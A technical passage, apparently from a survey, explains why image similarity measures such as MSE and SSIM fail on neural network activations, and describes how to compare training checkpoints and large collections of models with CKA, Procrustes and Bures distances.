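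The computation grows linearly with the number of models. A forward pass that records activations also produces these probabilities, so collecting both takes little extra work. The models don't need to share a tokenizer, because each vector contains one number per text. On the resulting map, models from the same family mostly lie close together.

Comparing these vectors shows how similar the models' predictions are, but not how similarly their layers arrange the inputs. Two models can make nearly the same predictions even when no rotation would align their activations, and only a signature computed from the activations can show that difference.

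## Why measures made for images fail on activations

The simplest way to compare two tables of activations is to subtract one from the other. Engineers compare a photograph with its compressed copy this way, and the number of operations grows only as nd. Subtraction works on images because both arrays use the same grid of pixels. The units of two independently trained networks have no such correspondence, so these measures can give near-zero similarity for representations that would match perfectly once aligned.

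### Measures that compare entry by entry

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between matching entries:

MSE = (1/nd) × sum over i and j of (Xᵢⱼ − Yᵢⱼ)²

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses this error in decibels, relative to the range L of possible values, which is 255 for an 8-bit image:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(L²/MSE)

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares averages, spreads and patterns. Baker, Pinard and Hammerling (2022), in *On a structural similarity index approach for floating-point data*, give it as the product of three terms:

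luminance = (2μ_Xμ_Y + C₁) / (μ_X² + μ_Y² + C₁)

contrast = (2σ_Xσ_Y + C₂) / (σ_X² + σ_Y² + C₂)

structure = (σ_XY + C₃) / (σ_Xσ_Y + C₃)

Here μ is a mean, σ a standard deviation and σ_XY the covariance between matching entries. The constants prevent division by zero and are usually set to C₁ = (0.01L)², C₂ = (0.03L)² and C₃ = C₂/2. This choice of C₃ simplifies the product of contrast and structure to (2σ_XY + C₂)/(σ_X² + σ_Y² + C₂).

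A program normally computes SSIM in an 11-by-11-pixel window, slides the window across the image and averages the results. *Linear and non-linear machine learning attacks on physical unclonable functions* (2023) notes that SSIM can also be computed once over the whole array. Both MSE and SSIM are common in image restoration. *Deep Learning for Atmospheric Turbulence Mitigation* (2026), for example, defines training losses from both. SSIM has known weaknesses even there. *CSIM* (El Ghazouali, El Hillali and colleagues, 2024) reports that it misses small local changes against a uniform background and can give misaligned images a high score.

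MSE and SSIM would save little computation on a large collection even if their scores were meaningful. In the running example, MSE takes 4.1 × 10⁷ multiplications per pair, 4,096 times fewer than a cross-covariance. But the total for all pairs is 1.2 × 10¹⁴, and the random sketch from the previous section needs less than twice that. Windowed SSIM needs more multiplications than exact CKA with stored Gram matrices, because averaging the products XᵢⱼYᵢⱼ over every window takes 22 per entry (11 along the rows and 11 along the columns). That comes to 2.6 × 10¹⁵ for all pairs, against 1.3 × 10¹⁵ for CKA.

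### Two models with swapped units

Suppose a layer has two units and receives three inputs. Unit 1 responds with (1, 0, −1) and unit 2 with (1, −2, 1). A second model has the same two units in the opposite order.

| Input | First model | Second model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, −2) | (−2, 0) | (2, −2) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−2, 2) |

Each column has a mean of zero, so the tables need no centring. XᵀX has rows (2, 0) and (0, 6), and XᵀY has rows (0, 2) and (6, 0). The squared entries of XᵀX, XᵀY and YᵀY each add up to 40, so CKA is 40/40 = 1.

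The elementwise measures, however, show almost no similarity between the two tables. The products of matching entries add up to 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the cosine between the tables, treated as lists, is 0. The squared differences add up to 16, so the MSE is 16/6 = 2.67. For SSIM over the whole array, both means are 0, so the luminance term is 1. The covariance is also 0, and each variance is 1.33. The values range from −2 to 1, so L is 3, C₂ is 0.0081, and SSIM is 0.0081/2.675 = 0.003.

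A layer that always outputs zero would score better than the second model on MSE, PSNR and SSIM:

| Compared with the first model | MSE | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units swapped | 2.67 | 5.3 dB | 0.003 |
| All zeros | 1.33 | 8.3 dB | 0.006 |

A researcher who used MSE to find the nearest match for a layer could pick a dead layer, whose activations are all zero, over a relabelled copy of the original. This is because the squared differences between two uncorrelated tables include the variance of both, while a table of zeros adds none.

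No published work seems to have tested SSIM or PSNR for comparing the hidden layers of independently trained networks. The case against them rests on measurements of closely related quantities and on failures that follow from the definitions alone.

### Position i is a different unit in each model

An elementwise measure assumes that entry (i, j) describes the same thing in both arrays. The rows of two activation tables correspond, but the columns generally don't if the models were trained independently, because the order of units is arbitrary and the basis of a residual stream can also be rotated.

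Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how badly this affects the cosine in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They gave the same texts to five embedding models, each of which turns a text into a vector of 768 numbers. For seven of the ten pairs of models, the average cosine between the two vectors for the same text was between −0.03 and 0.04. They also took a text's vector from one model and ranked 8,192 vectors from the other by their cosine with it. The correct text came on average at about rank 4,100, which is no better than guessing. A translation they learned between the models raised the cosine for these pairs to between 0.74 and 0.87, so the vectors did contain matching information.

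The other three pairs scored between 0.38 and 0.68 without translation, and the correct text almost always ranked first. All the models in these pairs use BERT as their backbone, so they probably kept some of its coordinates through later training. MSE would succeed and fail on the same pairs if the vectors have length 1, since the squared distance between them is then 2 − 2 × cosine.

Reordering the units would fix the swapped example, but units in real networks rarely have such exact counterparts. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared the neurons of five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random seeds. It scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another copy, minus a baseline, which was its highest correlation with randomly rotated neurons. In GPT2-medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or 1.3 per cent, scored above 0.5. That share is only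 a rough guide because it depends on the baseline. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that GPT2-medium could have a smaller share of such neurons than GPT2-small just because the baseline grows with model size.

One can also replace the columns with ones that correspond across models. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes relative representations, which list the cosines between each input's vector and the vectors of a few chosen inputs, called anchors, in the same model. Column 7 is then the similarity to anchor 7 in every model. If all three inputs in the swapped example serve as anchors, the two models produce identical tables and the MSE is 0. However, these columns come from a normalised Gram matrix, so the MSE compares relationships between inputs rather than individual units.

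### Neighbouring units are unrelated

SSIM's window groups nearby pixels because they usually belong to the same object or texture. In a table of activations, the window would group units and inputs that happen to be next to each other. Reordering both models' units in the same way keeps each unit matched with its partner but changes which entries share a window, which can change the score.

For example, four units might respond to one input with (1, 2, 5, 6) in one model and (2, 1, 6, 5) in another. If we simplify SSIM by using non-overlapping windows of two units and ignoring its constants, it is −1, because within each window one model's values rise while the other's fall. Swapping the second and third units in both models gives (1, 5, 2, 6) and (2, 6, 1, 5). The values in each window now rise together, and SSIM is 0.96. The MSE is 1 in both cases.

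This failure follows from the definition. Jha and colleagues used fully connected layers instead of convolutional ones in their translation network because embeddings, unlike images, "do not have any spatial bias". Activations from convolutional layers are a partial exception. The positions within one channel form a grid, so a window makes sense across those positions, but not across channels.

### Activations have no fixed range

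SSIM and PSNR need a value for L, the range of possible values. An 8-bit pixel can't exceed 255, but most activations have no upper limit, and a few units often reach values far beyond the rest. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), every trained transformer examined so far has a handful of coordinates hundreds or thousands of times larger than a typical activation.

These values differ greatly in size between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* measured a maximum of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found massive activations outside transformers too, in the convolutional image network ResNet18. Massive activations emerge during training, so two checkpoints of one model can need different values of L. *Hidden Dynamics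 of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) tracks their growth with the ratio of a layer's largest activation to its median.

A large L makes the SSIM constants so large that they hide differences between activations. With L = 8,000, C₂ is 57,600, and two unrelated sets of activations with mean 0 and variance 1 score 57,600/57,602, or 0.99997. With L = 40, C₂ is 1.44 and the same activations score 0.42. Because the activations are unrelated, both scores are above 0 only because of C₂.

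Baker and colleagues documented this failure on climate data. They applied the standard SSIM formula directly to simulated surface temperatures, comparing them with an array in which every entry was the average temperature. That array scored 0.73, although it contained none of the pattern. In a separate test on images of rainfall, they reduced K₂, the 0.03 in the formula for C₂, almost to zero, and the score of a compressed copy fell from 0.99 to 0.75.

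Their solution is to rescale the data to between 0 and 1, sort the values into 256 bins and set both constants to 10⁻⁸. This reduced the score of the constant array to 0.0002. This method would not work on a layer with massive activations. If the values have a range of 8,000, each bin is about 31 wide, and almost all the ordinary activations would fall into one or two bins.

MSE doesn't use L, but large activations can dominate it. A 2 per cent difference in a unit with a value of 8,000 adds 25,600 to the squared error for one input. If the other 4,095 units have variance 1 and are unrelated between the two models, together they add only about 8,200.

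Deleting the large units would discard something the network needs. Fahradyan and colleagues set the four largest activations to zero in a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, and its accuracy fell from 63 to 26 per cent. Removing four random activations had almost no effect. They also cite earlier work in which replacing massive activations with their averages barely changed a model's performance. Subtracting each column's mean should therefore remove much of the problem when the values are nearly constant. It helps less when each row is one token and only certain tokens have large values, because the column still mixes huge and ordinary entries.

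Unlike pixel values, activations can also be negative, and SSIM scores opposite activations as identical. If one model's values are (1, 3) and another's are (−1, −3), then without SSIM's constants, the luminance and structure terms are both −1, and their product is 1.

### Layers differ in width

Elementwise measures require arrays of equal size. Software can resize an image by interpolating between neighbouring pixels, but doing the same with neighbouring units makes no sense, because the value halfway between unit 7 and unit 8 doesn't describe anything in the network. Padding the narrower table with zeros makes the calculation possible, but the score then depends on where the extra columns go.

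By definition, these measures also fail when two representations have different widths, as they do in many real comparisons. Besides the five models with 768 units, Jha and colleagues used CLIP with 512 and a Qwen model with 2,560. Equal widths would not be enough, because independently trained models can also differ in the orientation, scale and curvature of their representations, as *SEMASIA* (2026), a collection of representations from many models, notes. CKA can compare representations of different widths, which allowed Kornblith and colleagues to find corresponding layers in networks of different architectures.

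### Image measures that use a neural network

Some newer image measures work with activations, but they are designed to judge how an image looks rather than to compare networks. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (Yang, Mandt and Theis, 2023) treats the perceptual quality of a reconstructed image as a goal in addition to low distortion.

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) passes two images through one fixed network. At each position in several layers, it scales the activation vectors to length 1, subtracts one from the other, weights the channels and squares the result. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers. Subtracting one image's channel 7 from the other's is valid because both images went through the same network. If each image went through a different network, LPIPS would have the same problem as MSE.

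One could instead use an LPIPS-style distance inside each network separately. This would give each network a table of distances between images, and correlating two networks' tables would be a form of representational similarity analysis. The correlation, not LPIPS, would then compare the networks.

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two collections of images, usually real and generated ones. It passes both through one fixed Inception network and computes the mean and covariance of each collection's features. The score is the squared distance between the means plus the squared Bures distance between the covariances.

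This formula has the same faults as any distance between feature covariances when it is used to compare two different networks. In the swapped example, the covariances are diag(1, 3) and diag(3, 1), so the distance is 8 − 4√3 ≈ 1.07, even though CKA is 1. The distance can also be 0 when the representations differ. This happens if the first model's units stay in order but its responses to inputs 1 and 2 are exchanged, which lowers CKA to 0.70. The formula is still useful for comparing two sets of inputs within one model, which is close to its original purpose.

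### Where image measures still work

Heatmaps are the simplest case. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a network's prediction, so its positions correspond to places in the image, not to hidden units. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) used SSIM to check whether quantisation, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits, changes these maps. It compared five image networks with their quantised copies on two small data sets, one of pizza and steak and the other of bikes and bicycles. The maps came from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, and LIME, which alters parts of the image and records how the prediction changes. The table shows the average SSIM scores for 8-bit copies.

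| Network | SSIM, Grad-CAM | SSIM, LIME | Correlation, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.975 | 0.979 | 0.987 |
| VGG19 | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.963 |
| ResNet18 | 0.866 | 0.763 | 0.825 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.796 | 0.333 | 0.384 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.639 | 0.195 | 0.228 |

EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps changed greatly even though its accuracy remained competitive. SSIM and ordinary correlation ranked the networks in the same order, so SSIM's sliding window added little here. The scores also describe explanations of the predictions, so they don't show how similar the hidden layers are.

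Elementwise measures also suit the hidden activations of a quantised copy, because each unit in the copy corresponds to one in the original. The quantisation method that Rabbi and colleagues used relies on this, since it sets each neuron's new weights to minimise the difference between the original and quantised outputs. MSE is a sensible choice for such a copy, preferably after dividing each unit's error by that unit's variance so that massive activations don't dominate. Windowed SSIM is still unsuitable for a table of units and inputs, because quantisation doesn't make neighbouring units related.

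Distillation, which trains a small student network to copy a larger teacher, can create a correspondence between the two networks. *Structural Knowledge Distillation for Object Detection* (de Rijk, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) used SSIM as part of the training loss. It rescaled the teacher's and student's feature maps to between 0 and 1 and compared matching channels in windows across image positions. The windows are meaningful here because neighbouring positions in a feature map correspond to neighbouring parts of the image.

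The RetinaNet student had an average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, of 36.4 without distillation. Training it to match the teacher raised this to 36.8 with squared differences, 38.7 with absolute differences and 40.1 with SSIM. Using only SSIM's structure term gave 39.6, and changing the window size made little difference.

De Rijk and colleagues also tested a learned layer that mixes the student's channels before the comparison. When teacher and student were both RetinaNets, the student scored 40.1 with or without the layer. When the teacher had a different detector and backbone, the layer raised the student's score from 39.8 to 40.9. The student could learn without the layer because the loss itself trains each of its channels to match the teacher's channel in the same position. Separately trained networks haven't had their channels matched this way, so SSIM's success as a training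 loss doesn't make it a valid way to compare them.

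## Following one model through its training checkpoints

The checkpoints of a single training run largely share unit coordinates, unlike independently trained networks. Distances between their feature covariances, and even plain subtraction, therefore measure real changes in the units. But units can drift or rotate over a long run, and measures that depend on the coordinates also include that movement as change.

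### How long the coordinates last

There is some reason to expect the shared coordinates to last over short spans of training. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the loss if the weights undo the rotation, so the gradient has no component along such a rotation. But Adam rescales each coordinate separately, so its updates can include some rotation, and over thousands of updates this could add up to a large one.

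The evidence is better for fine-tuning than for pretraining. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) compared a language model before and after it was adapted to images, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into a dictionary of feature directions. On text inputs, the adapted model's directions stayed close to the original's in every layer. On image inputs, they diverged in the early layers.

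*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) tracks the vectors that Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B look up for each word during pretraining. In Pythia, the distances between words matched grammatical categories best about 15 per cent of the way through training, but individual vectors kept moving well after that. Some of this movement was real change, since rare technical nouns moved closer to their plurals. Some could also be drift, because Papadimitriou and Prince didn't fit a rotation between checkpoints. Their result doesn't cover the activations of later layers.

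The method itself can also allow for drift. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fits one dictionary of features to a model's output vocabulary across all checkpoints. It gives each feature a separate direction at each checkpoint, so a feature keeps the same number even as its direction changes.

### Which checkpoints to compare

The number of comparisons depends on the design. Papadimitriou and Prince give the number of released checkpoints as 153 for Pythia-12B and 558 for OLMo-7B:

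| Design | C checkpoints | Pythia-12B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each with the next | C − 1 | 152 | 557 |
| Each with the final one | C − 1 | 152 | 557 |
| All pairs | C(C − 1)/2 | 11,628 | 155,403 |

Comparing each checkpoint with the next shows when the representation moves fastest, but not in which direction, because ten steps in one direction can have the same lengths as ten steps back and forth.

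Comparing each checkpoint with the final one shows when the final representation forms, but it misses changes that leave the similarity to the final checkpoint the same. Suppose a one-unit layer ends training with responses (1, 1, −1, −1) to cat, dog, car and bus. An early checkpoint has (1, −1, 1, −1), which groups cats with cars, and a later one has (1, −1, −1, 1), which groups cats with buses. Both have a CKA of 0 with the final checkpoint, so this comparison shows no change between them. But their CKA with each other is also 0, so the layer's grouping of the inputs has changed completely.

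Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and compared each epoch with both the run's own final state and the final state of a run from another random seed. Their triplet index is the share of input triples in which two representations place the same one of two inputs closer to the third, so unrelated representations score about 0.5. The score against the run's own final state rose steadily from about 0.5 to 1.0, which it had to reach because the last comparison is of the final state with itself. The score against the other seed also rose but never reached 1.0. This second rise is better evidence of convergence because the design of the comparison doesn't guarantee it.

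Comparing all pairs of checkpoints also shows where the representations plateau or return to an earlier state. For 100 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model in the running example, comparing matching layers by Procrustes distance takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ multiplications, about 4 per cent of the number needed to run the checkpoints. Computing the full matrix is therefore practical for a single run.

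A cheaper addition is to compare each checkpoint with the one two places later, which shows whether the path turns. Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks as Paths Through the Space of Representations*, measured angles between successive steps from layer to layer, and the same geometry applies to checkpoints. If a and b are the CKA of a checkpoint with its two neighbours, and c is the neighbours' CKA with each other, their definition reduces to

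cos θ = (c − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

where 180° means that the path goes straight on and 0° that it turns back. With a and b both 0.9, a straight path has c = 0.62 and a complete return has c = 1.

Checkpoints sorted by date may not all lie on a single training path. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) describes how the second training stage of OLMo 2 produces several separate "ingredients", whose weights the developers average to make the final model. Training doesn't lead from one ingredient to another, so each ingredient's checkpoints need their own sequence.

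### Path length and tortuosity

Adding up step lengths only makes sense for a true distance, and even a true distance may not be enough. Lange and colleagues give the example of a distance that is 1 between any two different representations. It obeys the triangle inequality, but the length of a path is just its number of steps. They therefore also require the distance between two points to equal the length of the shortest path between them. The arccosine of CKA meets this requirement.

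Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, used the Bures distance to measure how directly a representation forms. Let H be a layer's centred activation table at one checkpoint. The normalised covariance state is

ρ = HᵀH / tr(HᵀH)

which is the feature covariance divided by the total variance. Adding a constant to a unit or tripling every activation leaves it unchanged. The Bures distance between two such states runs from 0 to √2. Path length is the sum of the distances between successive checkpoints, displacement is the distance between the first and last, and tortuosity is path length divided by displacement.

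The triangle inequality means tortuosity is at least 1. If the checkpoints are close together, even the most direct route has a tortuosity slightly above 1, because displacement is measured in a straight line across a curved set of states. At a displacement of 1.1, this route's tortuosity is about 1.06.

Krishnagopal tested whether tortuosity rises when a network has to combine more factors. In the parity tasks, the label says whether an odd or even number of k factors are present. In the sign-pattern task, each combination of k signs has its own label. The networks were small multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, stacks of fully connected layers) and small residual convolutional networks. Average tortuosity was:

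| Task | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign pattern, MLP | 1.26 | 1.61 | 1.84 | 2.05 |
| Parity, MLP, stopped at 75% accuracy | 1.01 | 1.72 | 1.87 | 4.18 |
| Parity, MLP, 300 updates | 1.27 | 2.88 | 3.15 | 5.14 |
| Parity, rendered shapes, convolutional | 3.01 | 4.93 | 7.13 | – |
| Parity, CIFAR-10 photographs, convolutional | 1.54 | 4.41 | 8.13 | – |

In the CIFAR-10 task, each input was three photographs side by side, and the factors were whether each photo showed an animal or a vehicle. Average path length grew from 1.86 to 9.00 as k rose from 1 to 3, while displacement stayed between 1.1 and 1.2. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed almost all of this difference.

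The CIFAR-10 result is weaker than it looks, because Krishnagopal measured each path up to the epoch with accuracy closest to 70 per cent, and easy tasks reach that accuracy in fewer epochs. In one of the five runs with k = 1, path length equals displacement, presumably because the path had only one step. The 300-update MLP runs and the rendered-shape runs are better evidence because they trained for equal times.

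Tortuosity also predicted how far a network's representation would drift with further training. In 120 MLP runs, after controlling for k, a rise of one standard deviation in tortuosity was associated with 0.87 standard deviations more drift over 30 additional epochs. Displacement did not predict drift (p = 0.89). However, the regression didn't control for how fast the representation was moving at the end of training, and a network that was still moving quickly would have both a longer path and more drift afterwards.

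Tortuosity values from different studies aren't comparable unless the checkpoints have the same spacing. Keeping only every twentieth checkpoint reduced the sign-pattern result for k = 4 from 2.05 to 1.71, although the order of the four tasks stayed the same. The optimiser also affects path length, which averaged 1.55 with plain stochastic gradient descent and 1.95 with Adam at about the same accuracy.

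Krishnagopal cautions that the results describe geometry "in the network's training coordinates". Applying the same rotation to every checkpoint changed nothing, as it must mathematically, but this doesn't test the effect of rotation between checkpoints, which would lengthen the path. The task order also held with a distance based on CKA, both on average and in nine of ten individual runs. However, the paper describes computing this distance from the same covariance states. If so, it also depends on the coordinates, and the result is less reassuring than it would be with ordinary CKA, which ignores rotation.

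### Checkpoints of language models

The layers in Krishnagopal's experiments had only a few dozen units. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) measured step lengths during the fine-tuning of four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They ran the same 750 prompts through every checkpoint and recorded the last token's activations at five layers. Persistent homology summarised each layer's cloud of 750 points by the distances at which clusters merge and loops appear and close. The length of the step between two successive checkpoints was the difference between their records of loops.

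Most of the movement came early. To check this, Malhotra and colleagues shuffled the order of the checkpoints and recalculated the share of movement in the first third. The share was larger in the true order than after shuffling for 11 of 12 combinations of model and training objective. This check is worth copying, but it needs distances between all pairs of checkpoints, because shuffling can make any two of them neighbours.

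Early checkpoints also need to be close together. In Gemma-3-1B, movement peaked near step 20, but the regular checkpoints were 50 steps apart, so the peak was visible only in the additional checkpoints saved every 5 steps.

Simple statistics such as the point cloud's centre and total variance soon settled, while the loops kept changing. Rotation can't explain the changing loops, because persistent homology uses only the distances between points, which rotation preserves. But like eigenvalue signatures, persistent homology ignores which prompt produced which point.

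When models appear to converge also depends on the measure. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared checkpoints of Pythia, a transformer, with a trained Mamba, which has a different architecture. By 5,000 steps, about 4 per cent of training, Pythia's nearest neighbours for 10,000 tokens matched Mamba's about as well as they ever would. The overall shape of Pythia's covariance settled much later. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) compared dictionaries of activations from earlier checkpoints of smaller Pythia models with those from the last checkpoint. Only the first two layers converged, and not until the last third of training.

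Measuring one layer therefore doesn't show when the others settle, though a single layer is enough for some simpler measures. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) tracked the spread of the covariance's eigenvalues and found the same three phases at different depths, so it used only the last layer.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of similarity measure. *PRISM* (2026) used CKA to compare models before and after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. For one model, CKA at the final layer was about 0.63 on maths problems but 0.89 on Wikipedia and web text. Comparing models before and after the reinforcement learning that followed mid-training gave CKA above 0.998 on all the inputs tested.

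### A working procedure

The following procedure combines a measure tied to the coordinates with one that ignores them:

1. Choose a fixed set of inputs and run it through every checkpoint in the same order. Krishnagopal did this so that differences between samples could not look like movement. If the training data change during the run, use a separate set for each kind of text and report the results separately.
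2. At each checkpoint, accumulate a feature covariance and a random sketch for every layer, using the same random vectors throughout. For 100 checkpoints and 24 layers, the covariances take up 81 GB and the sketches about 10 MB.
3. Calculate two lengths for every step: the Bures distance between normalised covariances, and 1 − CKA from the sketches. With 1,000 numbers per sketch, the error in 1 − CKA is about 6 per cent of its value for similar checkpoints, or more if a few directions account for most of the variance.
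4. Recheck the steps that are large on either measure with Procrustes distance. Also recheck a few long spans, such as every tenth checkpoint, because a slow rotation may never produce a large step.

Step 4 needs stored activations, unlike step 2, so it requires running the selected checkpoints again. With one row per input, it may be simpler to keep the previous checkpoint's tables, about 2 GB for all 24 layers, and calculate the Procrustes distance between every two consecutive checkpoints. That takes 5.6 × 10¹⁴ multiplications for the whole run, less than 0.1 per cent of what running the checkpoints takes. The covariances and sketches are more useful with one row per token, because the same tables then take up 197 GB.

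Comparing step lengths requires knowing how many updates each step covers. The Pythia checkpoints listed in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) are 1 update apart at the start and 10,000 apart at the end. Dividing each length by the number of updates gives an average speed, but these speeds are comparable only if the representation moves in a straight line. If it moves at random, its displacement grows with the square root of the number of updates, so it will appear to move too slowly over long intervals.

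Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that a single direction can account for most of the variance in transformers. When it does, both measures in step 3 will mainly reflect changes in that direction. To measure change in the other directions, one can remove the earlier checkpoint's leading direction from both stored covariances and recalculate the Bures distance.

### How a rotation appears in the results

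The four-input example shows how to tell a rotation from other changes. In the table below, the original responses represent one checkpoint and a changed version represents the next. Each activation table is divided by its norm, so all three distances use the same scale.

| Change between checkpoints | Bures, feature covariances | Distance before alignment | Procrustes distance | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
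| Rotated by 45° | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 1 halved, unit 2 doubled | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Responses to "cat" and "car" exchanged | 0 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 0.06 |

A pure rotation gives a positive covariance step but a Procrustes distance of 0 and a CKA of 1. If all three measures show a change, the representation has changed by more than a rotation. If the covariance step is 0 but the other two measures show a change, the layer has rearranged its inputs without changing how its units vary together, so the procedure needs the sketch as well as the covariance.

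Real steps will usually mix rotation with other changes, and a single cross-covariance, XᵀY, is enough to separate them. If both tables are divided by their norms, the squared distance before alignment is 2 − 2 tr(XᵀY). The squared Procrustes distance is the same expression with the trace replaced by the sum of the singular values of XᵀY.

The gap between the two is the part of the squared distance that the best rotation removes. It equals the entire squared distance for the 45° rotation and 0 for the other two changes.

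The best rotation can also show which units moved. Kornblith and colleagues show that it is UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. A diagonal entry near 1 means the unit kept its position, and a large entry elsewhere in its row shows where it went.

For wide layers, it's safer to fit the rotation on half of the inputs and measure the remaining distance on the other half. A rotation of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million adjustable values, so with 10,000 inputs it can also fit noise, which would make ordinary change look like drift. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) points out that the activations determine the rotation only along directions in which they vary. The entries of UVᵀ for units that are almost always inactive are therefore weak evidence of whether those units moved.

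## Arranging many models by similarity

Unlike checkpoints, a collection of downloaded models has no natural order. A researcher with T representations may want to sort them into groups, find each one's nearest neighbours or draw a map. Each task requires a T by T table of distances, which has 2,878,800 distinct entries in the running example. The table is only useful if its entries behave like distances, and some common scores don't meet this requirement.

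### A score that breaks the triangle inequality

The triangle inequality means that the distance between two models is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Clustering relies on this, because if models A and C are both close to B, they should also be fairly close to each other.

The score 1 − CKA breaks the rule. Suppose A and C are the one-unit models from the section on signatures, whose responses to cat, dog, car and bus are (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), respectively. Model B has both units.

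| Score | A to B | B to C | A to C directly | A to C through B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − CKA | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Angle (arccosine of CKA) | 45° | 45° | 90° | 90° |
| Procrustes distance, tables divided by their norms | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 1.53 |
| The same distance squared | 0.59 | 0.59 | 2.00 | 1.17 |

A and C are 1.00 apart, the largest possible value, although each scored only 0.29 against B. Under the rule, they could be at most 0.59 apart. The last row shows that squaring a valid distance can also break the rule.

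CKA is a cosine, so the angle given by its arccosine is the distance between two points on a unit sphere, measured along the surface. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality because a path through a third point is never shorter than the direct arc.

The Procrustes distance between A and C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Applying the best rotation of C onto B, then the best rotation of B onto A, amounts to a single rotation of C that leaves it no further from A than this sum. The best direct rotation of C onto A does at least as well.

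Taking the arccosine of CKA doesn't change which of two pairs of models is more similar, so each model keeps the same nearest neighbours. Clustering methods that use only the order of the distances, such as single and complete linkage, also give the same clusters. Methods that average the distances or use them to draw maps can give different results.

### Generalised shape metrics

Williams and colleagues extend the argument about rotations to a whole family of distances. One chooses a set G of allowed changes to a representation and defines

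distance(X, Y) = smallest value of ‖X − YT‖ over all T in G

This is a metric if G meets two conditions. First, G must be a group, which means that it includes the option of changing nothing, making any two of its changes in a row is also a change in G, and every change can be undone by one in G. Second, each change must preserve distances. If G contains only reorderings of the units, the result is a strict one-to-one matching of units. If it contains all rotations and reflections, the result is Procrustes distance. Applying a fixed transformation to each table first, such as the partial whitening described earlier, gives further metrics.

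For convolutional layers, Williams and colleagues treat each image position as a separate row, which allows rotation across channels but not across positions. For a layer of 256 channels on a 14 by 14 grid, computing the cross-covariance this way takes 196 times fewer multiplications than flattening the grid. This measure is also better, because rotating a flattened layer can scramble the positions without changing the distance. In their tests, the measure stabilized with fewer images.

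They applied these metrics to two collections. The first was 48 regions of the mouse brain, using the Allen Brain Observatory's recordings of neurons during a 1,600-frame film clip. The second was 2,000 image networks with different architectures from the public database NAS-Bench-101, with five layers recorded from each.

Both collections contained violations of the triangle inequality, but these were not always common. When distance was measured as one minus the normalized Bures similarity, 17 of the 1,128 pairs of brain regions had a shorter detour through a third region. Among the first layers of the networks, 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs had a shorter detour. Collection size may explain part of this difference, since a pair of networks has 1,998 possible detours and a pair of brain regions has only 46. RSA with Spearman correlation gave violations for 14 pairs of brain regions. Replacing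 the brain score with a proper metric changed the hierarchical clustering moderately, and the two trees were about 85 per cent similar.

Williams and colleagues then used multidimensional scaling (MDS), which places each model at a point in ordinary space so that distances between points match the measured distances as closely as possible. With about 20 dimensions, 95 per cent of the distances were within about 5 per cent of their true values for the brain regions and within about 10 per cent for the networks. Two dimensions distorted the distances badly, so to draw a map they recommend scaling to 20 dimensions first and then plotting the two leading principal components. Lange and colleagues do the same with 15 dimensions.

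On the resulting brain map, cortical regions were separate from subcortical ones, and layers of the same region lay close together. A regression on the 20 coordinates also predicted each region's place in the anatomical hierarchy, but this test covered only 29 regions and left out two with extreme scores.

Surprisingly, regression on the networks' coordinates predicted test accuracy moderately well, even from the first layer, which has the same architecture in every network. Networks that were close together in the middle layer also tended to be close in the other four. All of the networks share the same overall structure, so this may not hold for a more varied collection.

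These experiments took 260 core-years (one core-year is one processor core running for a year), including pilots and some unpublished experiments. Comparing every pair of 2,000 networks takes 1,999,000 comparisons for each layer.

### Comparing every model with a few references

Most of these comparisons are unnecessary if the models vary in only a few dozen ways. One can instead compare each of the 2,400 representations with only 50 of them, chosen as references, or landmarks. That takes 1,225 comparisons among the references and 117,500 between the references and the rest, or 118,725 in total instead of 2,878,800. With Procrustes distance, this reduces the number of multiplications from 6.8 × 10¹⁷ to 2.8 × 10¹⁶, which is about 4 per cent of the number needed to run the models.

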